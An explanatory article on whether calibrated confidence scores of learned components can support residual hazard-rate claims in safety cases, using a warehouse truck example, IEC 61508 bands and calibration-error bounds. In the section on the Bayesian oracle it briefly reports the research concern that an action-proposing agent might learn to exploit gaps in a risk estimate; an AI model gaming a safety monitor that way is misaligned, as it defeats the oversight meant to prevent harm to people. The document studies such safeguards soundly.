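# Deriving residual hazard rates from calibrated confidence in safety arguments

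## Hazard rates, safety arguments and a model's confidence

Safety engineers work out how a machine can harm people and how to make that harm rare enough. A *hazard* is a state of the system that can lead to harm. When a driverless warehouse truck drives towards a person in its path, the hazard exists even if the person steps aside in time. The *hazard rate* is how often such states occur, and the *residual hazard rate* is the rate that remains after all safety measures are in place.

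Many newer machines rely on a component that learned its behaviour from examples, such as a camera model that tells people from empty floor. Engineers can't check its rules line by line because nobody wrote them. One way to argue that such a machine is safe is to use the confidence score that the model gives each answer. If the scores match how often the model is right, and the machine acts only on answers with very high scores, dangerous mistakes should be rare, and it should be possible to estimate their rate.

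### Rates per hour and rates per demand

Engineers measure the reliability of safety equipment differently depending on how often it has to act. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), sets the dividing line at once a year in its guidance on control systems. For equipment that has to act no more often than that, such as an emergency shutdown valve, engineers state a probability of failure on demand, where a *demand* is one occasion on which the equipment must respond. For equipment that acts more often or continuously, such as a truck that determines many times an hour whether its path is clear, they state dangerous failures per hour.

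The best-known scale for both kinds of number comes from IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, which the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes. It has four *safety integrity levels* (SILs), each with a band of permitted failure. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, reproduce the bands:

| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
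|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

In its overview of the standard, IEC (2022) gives the example of a plant that would have a fatal accident about once in ten years without protection. A safety function that cuts this risk by a factor of 80 reduces the frequency to about once in 800 years. The function fails on about one demand in 80, which puts it in the SIL 1 band. For functions rated by hourly failure rate, HSE accepts no claim below 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour, or one in roughly 114,000 years of continuous running.

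A SIL applies to a whole safety function, from the sensor through the logic to the brake or valve, so a camera model by itself has no SIL. Strictly speaking, the model by itself is not safe or unsafe either. Aravantinos and Schlicht (2020), in *Making the Relationship between Uncertainty Estimation and Safety Less Uncertain*, call the idea of making a neural network safe a frequent misconception among machine-learning researchers, because only the entire system can be safe or unsafe. Engineers can give a component a share of the system's target, which they derive from the top down.

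### The safety case

A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Its main claim ("the truck creates fewer than one hazard per million hours in this warehouse") is supported by smaller claims, each backed by evidence such as test results. It also lists the assumptions the argument depends on. An assessor, who may work for a certification body or a regulator, checks the argument for weaknesses.

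Safety cases suit machines with learned components because no detailed rules cover these machines yet. Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, recommend combining two arguments, one that the developers removed every fault they reasonably could, and another that the probability of a dangerous failure is below a stated target. They want both because a lenient target could otherwise excuse leaving avoidable faults in place. An argument from the model's confidence is of the second kind.

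### Scores, calibration and the threshold

A *classifier* is a model that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes. The model computes a raw number for each class, and a standard formula turns these numbers into scores between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. The score for a class is *e* raised to the power of its raw number, divided by the sum of the same powers for all classes. If a two-class model computes 7 for "clear" and 0 for "person", the score for "clear" is *e*⁷ / (*e*⁷ + 1), or about 0.9991. If it computes 6 instead of 7, the score is about 0.9975. The highest score is the model's *confidence score*.

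That formula doesn't guarantee that the score is the probability of being right. For that, the model needs *calibration*, which means that its scores match observed frequencies. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2024) gives the example of a model that looks for eye disease in scans. If the model is calibrated, eight of every ten scans to which it gives an 80% chance of disease show disease. The next table applies the same test to two invented models, each with 1,000 answers at each of four scores.

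| Confidence score | Right answers, calibrated model | Right answers, overconfident model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 600 | 520 |
| 0.80 | 800 | 690 |
| 0.95 | 950 | 880 |
| 0.999 | 999 | 985 |

The *calibration error* is the average gap between the score and the observed frequency of right answers. It is zero for the first model and about 0.07 for the second.

Untreated networks tend to resemble the second model. Aravantinos and Schlicht trace this to the training labels, which put all the probability on the correct class and none on the others, so training pushes the scores towards the extremes. Rudner and Toner add that training mainly rewards accurate answers, so a score of 99.9% need not mean a higher chance of being right than a score of 95%. They also note that the scores must add up to 1 across the classes, so the model cannot express "none of the above". This matters for any camera,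 because a two-class model must still divide the total between "clear" and "person" when grease is smeared across the lens.

The *threshold* is the lowest score at which the system acts on an answer. Answers that reach it are *accepted answers*, and all others go to the *fallback*, which is whatever the system does when it cannot rely on the model. Kläs and colleagues list the usual fallbacks: a second, simpler algorithm with a proven record, a lower speed, a manoeuvre that brings the machine to a safe state, or a request that a human take over. Humans are less reliable in this role than people tend to assume. For an operator who has to respond to an alarm, HSE's typical figure is one failure in ten demands, and it thinks one in a hundred is the best achievable with exceptional care. *Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022) gives automatic emergency braking as a case where there is no time for a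 human to take over.

The *accepted error rate*, known in machine learning as "selective risk", is the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Only some of these errors are hazardous. A *hazardous error* is a wrong accepted answer of a kind that can cause the hazard.

### The warehouse truck

For example, a driverless truck might move pallets through a warehouse where people also walk. It makes 100 path decisions an hour. For each one, a camera model classifies the floor ahead as "clear" or "person". The truck drives on if the result is "clear" with a score of at least 0.999, which happens in 90% of decisions. In the other 10%, it falls back to stopping.

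If the model mistakes a pallet for a person, the truck loses a little time. The hazardous error is a "clear" answer with confidence of 0.999 or above while somebody stands in the path. A separate laser scanner on the truck catches 99 of every 100 wrong "clear" answers and stops the truck. The target is one hazard per million hours of operation, or 10⁻⁶ per hour. This rate is on the border between SIL 1 and SIL 2 in the table of bands, but the comparison is loose because the bands apply to failures of a safety function, while the target applies to the hazard itself.

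Suppose the manufacturer argues in its safety case that the model is calibrated, that the truck drives only when the model reports "clear" with a confidence of 0.999 or more, that the scanner catches most of what the model misses, and that the hazard rate therefore meets the target. Calibration is a property of the model's scores, but a hazard rate is measured per hour of operation, so the argument needs several premises to connect them.

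### Three meanings of "confidence"

Engineers use "confidence" to mean three different things, which confuses discussions of safety arguments early on. The first is the model's confidence score for a single answer.

The second is the statistical *confidence level* of a bound computed from a test. A bound at the 95% level comes from a procedure that would give a true bound in at least 95% of repeated tests. Kläs and colleagues give the example of a model that recognises stop signs and must miss fewer than 0.2% of them, at a confidence level of 99.99%. On 100,000 test images, 0.2% would be 200 misses, but the test must show fewer than 149, because a model with a true miss rate slightly above 0.2% could by luck miss somewhat fewer than 200.

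*Assurance confidence*, the third kind, is how strongly an assessor may believe a claim in the safety case. The international vocabulary standard that Kläs and colleagues cite defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be achieved". No formula derives this kind of confidence from the other two. Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, illustrates this with a company that makes coins for tossing. By tossing its coins many times, the company can show at a high confidence level that they are fair. But it did all its tossing indoors, in summer, during office hours, and the customer wants to toss coins on winter evenings in a windy beer garden. The arithmetic is still correct, but whether it should persuade the customer depends on whether wind and cold affect a toss, which the company did not test.

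The model's confidence, the statistical confidence level and the assessor's confidence in the safety claim can vary independently. Even if the truck's model gives 0.9999 to every answer, a test on fifty images would support only a weak bound. A test on a million images could support a tight bound at the 99.99% confidence level, but an assessor who learned that all the images came from a different warehouse would still be right to have little confidence in the claim.

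### Whether software can have a failure probability

The argument for the truck assumes that the camera model has a meaningful probability of failure. Many safety engineers deny that ordinary software has one, because they distinguish random from systematic failures. A relay wears out at an unpredictable moment, and engineers can run a thousand relays and count how many fail. A program doesn't wear out, and given the same state and input it produces the same output, right or wrong. The IEC overview therefore classes software errors as systematic failures, together with wrong specifications and human error.

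Aravantinos and Schlicht explain why standards do not try to estimate a failure rate for such faults. Each failure is reproducible, so once engineers have found it, they have no excuse for not fixing the fault. A failure rate measured by running the program would then no longer describe the repaired version. Standards instead prescribe working methods, such as tests that together execute every statement in the code, with stricter methods for more dangerous functions.

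That approach depends on conditions that learned components violate. Rueß and Burton list the assumptions of classical safety engineering: a responsible human to fall back on, behaviour regular enough to test, a well-defined operating context, and a correct and complete specification before the system goes into use. Nobody can specify in pixels what a person looks like, which is why the truck has a learned model. Executing every statement of the network's code would reveal almost nothing about whether it overlooks people in grey overalls.

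Aravantinos and Schlicht argue that a neural network, although it is software, fails in a way that resembles random failure. Shifting a pedestrian slightly in an image may change the network's output. Strictly, this failure is systematic, because the two images differ. But two runs of a piece of hardware also differ, down to the state of its atoms, and engineers call its failures random because they cannot know or control those differences. Nor can they predict how a deep network will treat two nearly identical images, whereas they can follow the logic of a rule-based program. Aravantinos and Schlicht therefore conclude that a check on the model's uncertainty can serve as the equivalent of a hardware fault detector, whose success rate engineers measure.

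Kläs and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without the analogy, and their argument is stronger because it does not depend on networks being hard to understand. Standards set a probability target for a complete safety function, such as collision avoidance, and systematic faults contribute to that function's real failure rate whether or not anyone counts them. Some of these faults always survive development, and in learned components many do. It is therefore reasonable to estimate how often operation will trigger them, especially since good techniques for doing so exist. The randomness comes from which input arrives next, and it would remain even if engineers understood the network perfectly.

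Daniels and Tudor reject this reasoning for software in general. They agree with DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, that developing software to a given level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate for that software". Their main objection is that the statistics treat each run of a program like a coin toss, with the same chance of success every time. They describe a program that counts its own runs and fails when the counter overflows, so that it runs perfectly 65,535 times and is then certain to fail. Another program, which mishandles 29 February, would have run without fault for 35,040 hours if started on 1 March 2016, and failed the next day. In support of the DO-178 approach, they write that in nearly 30 years no airliner in passenger service was lost because software developed to DO-178B or its successor failed to implement its requirements.

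Ladkin replied in the same journal that these are examples of bad statistics. Treating runs as coin tosses requires defining what counts as one trial, starting each trial from the same internal state, and making sure that earlier trials do not influence later ones. The counter violates these conditions. The leap-year program takes the date as an input, and runs on past dates are not evidence about future dates. The method works where the conditions hold, and Ladkin cites the emergency shutdown systems of British nuclear reactors, for which regulations require statistical evaluation.

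The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Daniels and Tudor accept that the coin-toss model may fit a simple interlock that keeps no memory between runs, and Ladkin accepts that nobody should simply copy numbers out of Annex D, the part of IEC 61508 on judging software by its operating history. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, had already criticised the annex as sparse and sometimes misleading. IEC lists a revision of it among the changes for the standard's third edition. The draft of that edition's first part hosted by the British standards body BSI also brings some artificial intelligence within the standard's scope, though it covers one class only in combination with further requirements from a separate document.

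The aviation record is of little use for assessing the truck. It shows that careful methods produce software that meets its written requirements, but Daniels and Tudor themselves call the requirements the weakest part. A camera model has no written requirements at the level of detail where it fails.

Ladkin's conditions are more useful. If the model has fixed weights and no memory between images, every decision starts from the same state. Independence is less certain, because a person the model overlooks in one decision may still be there, and be overlooked again, in the next. The failure probability, if there is one, depends on both the model and the mix of scenes it meets, so new lighting or a new colour of overalls can change it even when the software stays the same. Retraining the model changes it too, and under Daniels and Tudor's rule for new software versions, the test then has to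 start again.

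## The step from a confidence threshold to a hazard rate

To turn the camera model's scores into a number of hazards per hour, the truck's manufacturer has to claim five things:

1. The confidence score is calibrated at every level above the threshold.
2. The manufacturer has tested enough cases to justify that claim.
3. The scenes that the truck meets in use resemble the scenes in the test data.
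4. The truck drives only on accepted answers, and its fallback, stopping, is safe.
5. The manufacturer knows the factors that turn errors into hazards: how many decisions the truck makes per hour, what share of the answers it accepts, and what share of the wrong accepted answers lead to a hazard.

If all five are true, multiplication gives a limit on the hazard rate, but any of them can fail. Scores may match frequencies on average but not near the top of their range, a test may be too small to reveal rare errors, the warehouse lighting may change, a stopped truck may block a fire exit, and a model that misses a person once may keep missing them for several decisions.

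The calibration premise only has to rule out overconfidence, because a model that is right more often than its scores imply makes the truck stop too often but doesn't make it dangerous. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) offers one-sided tests that reject an overconfident model and accept a cautious one. It also treats testing as the only way to support a calibration claim for learned models, so the manufacturer can't get the first premise from the model's design and skip the second.

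### Deriving the formula

Park, Li and colleagues (2020), in *PAC Confidence Predictions for Deep Neural Network Classifiers*, define calibration as a condition on every possible score. Writing *s* for the score of the model's answer, the condition is:

P(answer is right | *s* = *v*) = *v*, for every *v* between 0 and 1.

Now take only the accepted answers, those with *s* at or above the threshold *t*, and sort them into groups by score. In the group with score *v*, a share 1 − *v* of the answers is wrong. Averaging over the groups, and giving each group weight according to its size, yields the accepted error rate:

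accepted error rate = 1 − (mean score of the accepted answers) ≤ 1 − *t*.

The inequality holds because every accepted answer scores at least *t*, so their mean score is also at least *t*. Suppose that of 10,000 accepted answers, 6,000 score 0.999, 3,000 score 0.9995 and 1,000 score 0.9999. The expected numbers of errors are 6, 1.5 and 0.1, which add up to 7.6. The expected error rate is therefore 0.00076, which is below the limit of 0.001.

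The remaining factors come from the fifth premise. Let *D* be the number of demands per hour, *a* the share of answers that the system accepts, and *h* the share of wrong accepted answers that become hazards. Then:

hazard rate ≤ *D* × *a* × (1 − *t*) × *h*.

The formula counts no hazards from the fallback, which is why the argument also has to claim that stopping is safe.

For the truck, *D* is 100, *a* is 0.9 and 1 − *t* is 0.001. Since the truck accepts only "clear" answers, every wrong accepted answer is a hazardous error, and *h* depends only on the laser scanner, which misses one in 100. The result is 100 × 0.9 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.0009 hazards per hour, or one about every 1,100 hours. A truck that works two eight-hour shifts a day could produce a hazard every ten weeks. The target is one hazard every million hours, so the argument's limit is 900 times too high.

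The manufacturer could fairly reply that 0.0009 is a ceiling and that most accepted answers score far above 0.999. The exact form of the derivation allows for this. If the accepted scores average 0.99999, the rate falls to 0.000009 per hour, which is still nine times the target and now depends on scores of 0.99999 and higher being accurate.

### What the target asks of the model

Turning the formula round gives the accepted error rate that the truck needs:

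0.000001 / (100 × 0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 0.0000011,

or about 1.1 errors in a million accepted answers. A threshold of 0.999999 would be enough on paper, provided that a score of 0.999999 really does mean one error in a million.

The scoring formula makes this condition easy to violate. In a two-class model, scores of 0.999, 0.99999 and 0.999999 correspond to gaps of about 6.9, 11.5 and 13.8 between the two raw numbers. If training has stretched the raw numbers by a fifth, a gap that should be 11.5 becomes 13.8, and the truck makes ten times as many errors as its scores imply. The same stretch is hard to notice at lower scores.

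Published calibration errors are much larger. Park and colleagues measured an error of 4.79% for a standard image classifier on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. Temperature scaling, which divides the classifier's raw outputs by one fitted constant, reduced this to 1.66%. Histogram binning, which replaces each score with the frequency of right answers among similar scores, reduced it to 0.99%. These are averages over all scores on a task with many classes, so they don't measure the error near 0.999999. Still, the lowest is about 9,000 times the error rate allowed for the truck.

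*Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) defines *conservative calibration error* as the largest amount by which any score exceeds the true frequency. If this amount is *c*, the accepted error rate is at most 1 − *t* + *c*. For the truck, this bound must stay below 0.0000011, so the manufacturer can't prove the target this way unless *c* is about one in a million or less, however high it sets the threshold.

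### Why engineers find the argument attractive

A test before release gives one error rate for all conditions together, whereas a confidence score comes with each answer, while the truck can still stop. For this reason, *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (2021), a review of the field, describes confidence measures as useful stand-ins for prediction error, and says calibrating them is crucial. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (2024) gives the example of an aircraft approaching a runway, where the controller must decide in time whether to land or abort. It argues that even bad predictions can be useful if engineers understand well how the errors are distributed. A model that is wrong in 5% of all cases could have a very low error rate among accepted answers if nearly all its mistakes had low scores.

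Raising the threshold increases safety but reduces availability. In the next table, the row for 0.999 matches the truck as described so far, and the accepted shares in the other rows are invented.

| Threshold | Share of answers accepted | Stops per hour | Hazard rate at most, per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 97% | 3 | 0.0097 |
| 0.999 | 90% | 10 | 0.0009 |
| 0.9999 | 75% | 25 | 0.000075 |
| 0.99999 | 55% | 45 | 0.0000055 |
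| 0.999999 | 35% | 65 | 0.00000035 |

At the strictest setting, the truck meets its target but stops more than once a minute. A manager can use this table to discuss the trade-off without knowing about neural networks.

The last column also requires no new tests. Once the manufacturer has established calibration, it can read off an error rate for any threshold, including thresholds so high that the test data contain no errors above them. The evidence is thinnest at those high thresholds, but the ability to use any threshold is the argument's most tempting feature, because a single property of the model appears to guarantee whatever error rate the customer asks for.

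Some writers reject the whole approach. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (2026), a literature review, describes confidence in a section headed "Confidence Is Not Safety" as a property of the model's internal computation that cannot guarantee that a physical action is permissible. This is a good objection to inferring safety directly from a confidence score. It has less force against the full argument, because the five premises are meant to connect the model's computation to what happens in the warehouse. The dispute is then over whether the manufacturer can support those premises.

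### Published arguments that come close

Related literature contains most parts of the argument, but seldom all of them together. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists a "threshold-based argument" among its types of safety argument, where the threshold is a limit on acceptable risk rather than on confidence. Such an argument uses formal analysis or statistical modelling to show that a system's estimated residual risk is acceptable, and so ties a number directly to the main safety claim. The truck's argument is of this type, but the type does not require the number to come from confidence scores.

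*Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning*, a short "vision paper" by Kaindl and Kramer (2020), comes closest to an explicit proposal. It suggests verifying systems with two kinds of error probability, those that engineers estimate in controlled experiments and those that the classifier itself outputs. Engineers would carry these probabilities through the hazard analysis and compare the result with a *tolerable hazard rate*, the highest rate that a safety standard or authority permits. The paper covers the start and end of the truck's argument but omits most of the steps between them. It doesn't require calibration, and its worked-out part relies instead on a *generalisation bound*, an upper limit on the model's true error rate that engineers compute from the errors on the training data plus a penalty for the model's complexity.

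Kaindl and Kramer admit that such bounds still differ from measured error rates by orders of magnitude, although the bounds rank models in roughly the right order. A bound that loose can help engineers choose between two camera models, but it can't support a claim of one error in a million. Kaindl and Kramer also note that neither ISO 26262, the safety standard for road vehicles, nor the software part of IEC 61508 requires failure probabilities for software. If they are right, a manufacturer can't cite either standard to justify inferring a hazard rate from a confidence threshold.

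Two groups take the top-down half of the argument much further without using the score as a probability. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, start from a safety target for a whole robot. They search systematically for ways its functions can go wrong, and divide the target among the components using fault trees, which are diagrams that trace a hazard back to combinations of causes. This gives the learned component a maximum permitted probability of misclassifying a random input. To show that the component meets this limit, they combine how often each kind of input occurs in use with how stable the model's answers are when an input changes slightly. Their claim covers all inputs, with no threshold and no rejected answers.

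Kläs and colleagues do include rejected answers. In their stop-sign example, a missed sign counts as a safety violation only if the component passes on the wrong answer without a warning. The safety case can therefore include credit for a run-time check, but only for what the check catches in a test. They suppose a model that misses about 200 of 100,000 signs and a check that flags 85 of those misses, or 42.5%. The safety case may claim only about 30%, the lower limit at a confidence level of 99.99%. With an allowance of 0.05% for use outside the operating scope (the conditions for which engineers specified and tested the component), this credit modestly raises the permitted miss rate in testing, from 0.15% to about 0.21%. A manufacturer that trusted the scores could have claimed far more credit for the same check.

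Ruchkin and colleagues give the most careful formal version of the step from calibrated confidence to safety. They first verify by computer that a vehicle with a neural network controller is safe as long as certain assumptions hold, such as sensor noise staying below a limit. They then build a monitor for each assumption to estimate the probability that the assumption holds at that moment, and combine the estimates by multiplying them or taking a weighted average. If each monitor has a small calibration error, the combined confidence is close to the true chance of safety.

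For that result to hold, the model of the vehicle must account for most of its safe behaviour, breaking an assumption must usually lead to failure, and the rule that combines the monitors must itself be calibrated with respect to the assumptions. Ruchkin and colleagues tested the method on an underwater vehicle and a car that must climb a hill, and the combined monitors predicted safety violations better than the individual ones. Their theorem covers the chance that the vehicle stays safe, given what its monitors have observed so far. To get hazards per hour, an engineer would still need the demand rate and the other factors in the truck's formula.

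### Blocking an action by its probability of harm

The same argument applies if the system estimates the probability that an action will cause harm, instead of its confidence in an answer, and blocks the action when the estimate exceeds a limit *C*. If the estimates are calibrated, the share of permitted actions that end in harm is at most *C*, and the rate of harm per hour is at most (actions per hour) × (share permitted) × *C*.

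For the truck's two-class model, the two forms are the same rule, because driving when "clear" scores at least 0.999 means blocking when "person" scores more than 0.001. They differ if the estimate is for the hazard itself, with the scanner taken into account. The factor *h* then drops out of the formula, and *C* has to be about 1.1 in 100 million. The estimator also has to account correctly for the scanner as well as the camera.

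Robotics researchers use several versions of this rule. Bernhard, Hart and colleagues (2022), in *Risk-Based Safety Envelopes for Autonomous Vehicles Under Perception Uncertainty*, apply it to distance. They compute the clear space a vehicle must keep around itself and limit the probability that it actually needs more. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) applies the rule to a predicted collision risk. It sets the limit by *conformal prediction*, a method that picks a cut-off from held-out examples so that the share of misses stays below a chosen level. The claimed guarantee is "on the calibration split", meaning the held-out examples themselves, so whether it carries over to a real warehouse depends on how closely the warehouse resembles them.

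Park and colleagues tested a robot that used the estimate without correcting it. The simulated robot moved through furnished rooms using a camera, and a network estimated from each image the probability that the robot could no longer stop safely. In one version, the robot stopped whenever this probability reached the share of unsafe runs the designers would tolerate. This version tended to be too optimistic, and when the tolerated share was 3%, more than 3% of runs were unsafe. The network's estimates may have been wrong, but the excess could also have arisen because a run contains many decisions and each one adds risk.

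Park and colleagues' own method sets the limit from data. It multiplies the share of runs that go wrong without any check by the share of dangerous moments that the network fails to flag, using a cautious upper estimate of each. In the tests, the method kept the robot within the tolerated rate, while the unprotected robot was safe in only about 30% of runs. However, the protected robot reached its goal less often. The guarantee applies per run and only in the simulator, and they don't address the move to a physical robot.

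### Replacing calibration with a set of theories

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, keep the rule of blocking actions above a limit *C* but do not assume a calibrated estimate. Their system uses a list of theories. Each theory gives a complete account of how observations arise and assigns a probability of harm to each action. It starts with a *prior weight*, which measures how plausible it is before any data. As observations come in, theories that predicted them well gain weight, and the updated weight is called the *posterior weight*.

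They explain the idea with a committee whose members hold different theories, all compatible with the evidence. One member is right, but nobody knows which. A majority vote can fail, because the member who is right may be in the minority. Listening to the most pessimistic member is always safe, since the true probability of harm can't be higher than that member's estimate. But it may also prevent the system from ever acting, so the system should ignore members whose theories have become implausible.

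Two results make this precise. The first assumes that the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution. After enough observations, the theory with the largest product of posterior weight and harm probability gives a harm probability at least as high as the true one, but the result does not specify how many observations are enough. The second result allows the distribution to change over time. The system ranks the theories by posterior weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all those ranked above it. Its estimate is the highest harm probability among the theories it keeps. If α is smaller than δ times the prior weight of the true theory, where δ is the chance of failure that the designers accept, then with probability at least 1 − δ the estimate never falls below the true probability of harm.

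The assumption that replaces calibration is therefore that the true theory is on the list and has a prior weight above zero. This assumption also partly replaces the premise that use resembles the test data, since the true theory may describe a world that changes. An engineer can check calibration by counting right and wrong answers, but no count can show that the list contains the true theory. A smaller prior weight also requires a smaller α. If the true theory starts with a weight of one in a million and the designers accept a 1% chance of failure, α must be below one in 100 million. The system then keeps theories that are almost certainly false, and any of them can block an action.

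Bengio and colleagues tried the method on a simulated game in which an agent chooses among ten options on each of up to 25 turns. Higher rewards are better up to a limit, above which the game explodes and ends. The rewards depend on a hidden pattern of ten binary digits. The agent started with equal weight on each of the 1,024 possible patterns, so the experiment satisfied the central assumption by construction. The system blocked almost every option and earned little when α was close to 0, but when α was close to 1 it blocked few and the game often exploded.

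With a large α, the system overestimated harm for most actions but usually underestimated it for actions whose true probability of harm was 0.5. Its good overall record came from the less dangerous actions, just as a low average calibration error can come from answers that the truck never accepts. Even a version of the system with access to the true probabilities often let the game explode when *C* was 0.1 because, as Bengio and colleagues explain in a footnote, 25 actions with a 10% risk each add up to a 93% chance of an explosion. To bound the total risk, the limit per action has to be multiplied by the number of actions, which is *D* in the truck's formula.

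For any realistic problem, the list of theories is too long to work through exactly, so Bengio and colleagues expect a neural network to estimate the posterior weights. They list correcting for the network's errors as an open problem. They also ask how to ensure that the agent proposing the actions hasn't learned to exploit gaps in the risk estimate. Someone would then have to show that the network's estimates aren't too low, which is close to the calibration premise again.

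## What kind of calibration the step needs

The formula for the truck's hazard rate assumes calibration at every score. Researchers also use "calibration" for several other properties, some weaker and some much stronger, so a manufacturer can easily have evidence for one property while its hazard claim depends on another.

| Where calibration holds | Condition | Hazard claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
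| On average, all answers | The mean score equals the share of right answers | None for a truck with a threshold |
| On average, accepted answers | The same, counting only answers at or above the threshold | A rate per hour at that threshold, averaged over the test conditions |
| At each score | Of the answers with score *v*, a share *v* is right | The same rate at any threshold |
| Per class | The condition at each score holds for "clear" answers by themselves | A rate for the hazardous kind of error |
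| Per group of inputs | The condition holds by day, by night and in each aisle | A rate for each shift or aisle |
| Per individual input | The score is the chance of being right on that very scene | A probability for each single decision |

If the truck's threshold is fixed, the accepted answers, taken together, only need to be right as often as their mean score implies, because the derivation used only that mean. The manufacturer needs calibration at each score only if it wants to move the threshold.

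Calibration on average over all answers is too weak. Suppose half of a model's answers score 0.999 and are right 98.9% of the time, while the other half score 0.6 and are right 61% of the time. The mean score and the fraction of right answers are both 0.7995. But the truck accepts only the upper half, where the error rate is 0.011 rather than the 0.001 the manufacturer claims.

### How calibration error enters the bound

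No real model is perfectly calibrated, so the argument needs a version of the formula that allows for calibration error. Let *CE* be this error, the average gap between score and frequency over all answers.

The accepted error rate equals 1 minus the mean accepted score, plus the average amount by which accepted scores exceed the true frequency. That excess is never larger than the average gap among accepted answers. The gaps of the accepted answers can't add up to more than the gaps of all answers, and the accepted answers are a share *a* of the total, so their average gap is at most *CE* ÷ *a*. Therefore:

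accepted error rate ≤ (1 − mean accepted score) + *CE* ÷ *a*.

A calibration error of 0.01 is good by published standards. For the truck, with *a* at 0.9, this error makes the second term about 0.011 and raises the bound from 0.001 to about 0.012. Raising the threshold doesn't help, because the truck then accepts fewer answers and the same calibration error may be concentrated in them. The next table uses the accepted shares from the earlier table of thresholds.

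| Threshold | Share accepted | Error bound, perfect calibration | Error bound, *CE* = 0.01 | Hazards per hour at most, *CE* = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 97% | 0.01 | 0.020 | 0.0197 |
| 0.999 | 90% | 0.001 | 0.012 | 0.0109 |
| 0.9999 | 75% | 0.0001 | 0.013 | 0.0101 |
| 0.99999 | 55% | 0.00001 | 0.018 | 0.0100 |
| 0.999999 | 35% | 0.000001 | 0.029 | 0.0100 |

The last column levels off because the accepted share cancels when the error bound goes into the hazard formula:

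hazard rate ≤ *D* × *h* × (*a* × (1 − mean accepted score) + *CE*).

For the truck, *D* × *h* is 100 × 0.01, or 1 per hour, so the bound on hazards per hour cannot fall below the calibration error. If that error is 0.01, the bound is at least one hazard in 100 hours. To reach the target of one in a million hours, the manufacturer would have to show a calibration error below one in a million.

This worst case assumes that all the miscalibration is overconfidence among the accepted answers. A real model can do far better. The plant-health classifier in *CropCop* (2026) had a calibration error of 1.58%, yet only 82 of its wrong answers scored above 0.95, 18 above 0.99 and none above 0.999. The true error rate above 0.999 may still not be zero, and how low a rate the result supports depends on how many answers scored that high. But the result does suggest that the manufacturer would do better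 to measure overconfidence among the accepted answers alone than calibration error averaged over all scores.

### Why a measured calibration error can mislead

An engineer would need many answers with a score of exactly 0.99937 to estimate the share that are right, but a test may contain only one. The usual solution is *binning*, in which the engineer sorts the answers into intervals by score, compares the mean score with the share of right answers in each interval, and averages the gaps.

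Within an interval, overconfidence and underconfidence cancel. With 15 intervals of equal width, a common choice, the top one runs from 0.933 to 1 and contains every answer that the truck could accept. Suppose half the answers in this interval score 0.95 and are right 98% of the time, and the other half score 0.999 and are right 96.9% of the time. The mean score and the share of right answers are both 0.9745, so the measured gap is zero. A truck with a threshold of 0.999 would be wrong on 3.1% of the answers it accepted.

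Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, proved that a model's binned calibration error is never larger than its true one. They also showed that, for any choice of intervals, there are cases where the binned error is 0 and the true error is at least 0.49. They then recalibrated an ImageNet classifier and measured its calibration on 25,000 other images. With fifteen intervals, the measured error was about 0.02, but finer intervals showed that the true error was at least twice as high. The classifier is old, but the proof applies to any model with continuous scores.

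Chance pushes the estimate in the other direction. If a perfectly calibrated model gives 1,000 answers a confidence of 0.999 each, one error is expected, but the test will often contain none, or two or three. Chance alone produces an average gap between confidence and accuracy of about 0.0007, some 700 times the calibration error allowed for the truck. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found that the bias of the usual estimates grows as a model approaches perfect calibration, which is where a safety argument needs them most. According to *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026), part of this bias can't be removed, even when the aim is only to estimate the binned error.

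Newer estimators avoid intervals, but it matters whether they overestimate or underestimate the calibration error. *V-ECE* (2026) describes one that trains a second model to correct the scores and measures how much the correction helps. The result is, in expectation, a lower bound on the true calibration error, so an assessor can use it to reject a claim of good calibration, but a manufacturer can't use it to support one.

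A safety case needs an upper bound on calibration error, and *Measuring Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) offers two. One assumes that the curve from scores to frequencies has limited total movement up and down. The other modifies the classifier so that its calibration error is easier to bound, with almost no loss of performance. The second is more attractive for a safety case because it doesn't require defending an assumption about the shape of an unknown curve.

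### Recalibration

Engineers can correct a model's scores after training, using labelled examples held out from training. Besides temperature scaling and histogram binning, they can use *Platt scaling*, which fits an S-shaped curve with two constants, or *isotonic regression*, which can fit any staircase shape that never goes down. Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025), in *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, separate these from methods that change the training, such as averaging several networks or training on deliberately disturbed inputs.

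The correction can be large near the top of the scale. If training stretched the truck's raw numbers by a fifth, temperature scaling should find a constant of about 1.2. A gap of 7 between the two raw numbers then becomes 5.83, and the score falls from 0.9991 to 0.9971, so the truck now stops instead of accepting the answer.

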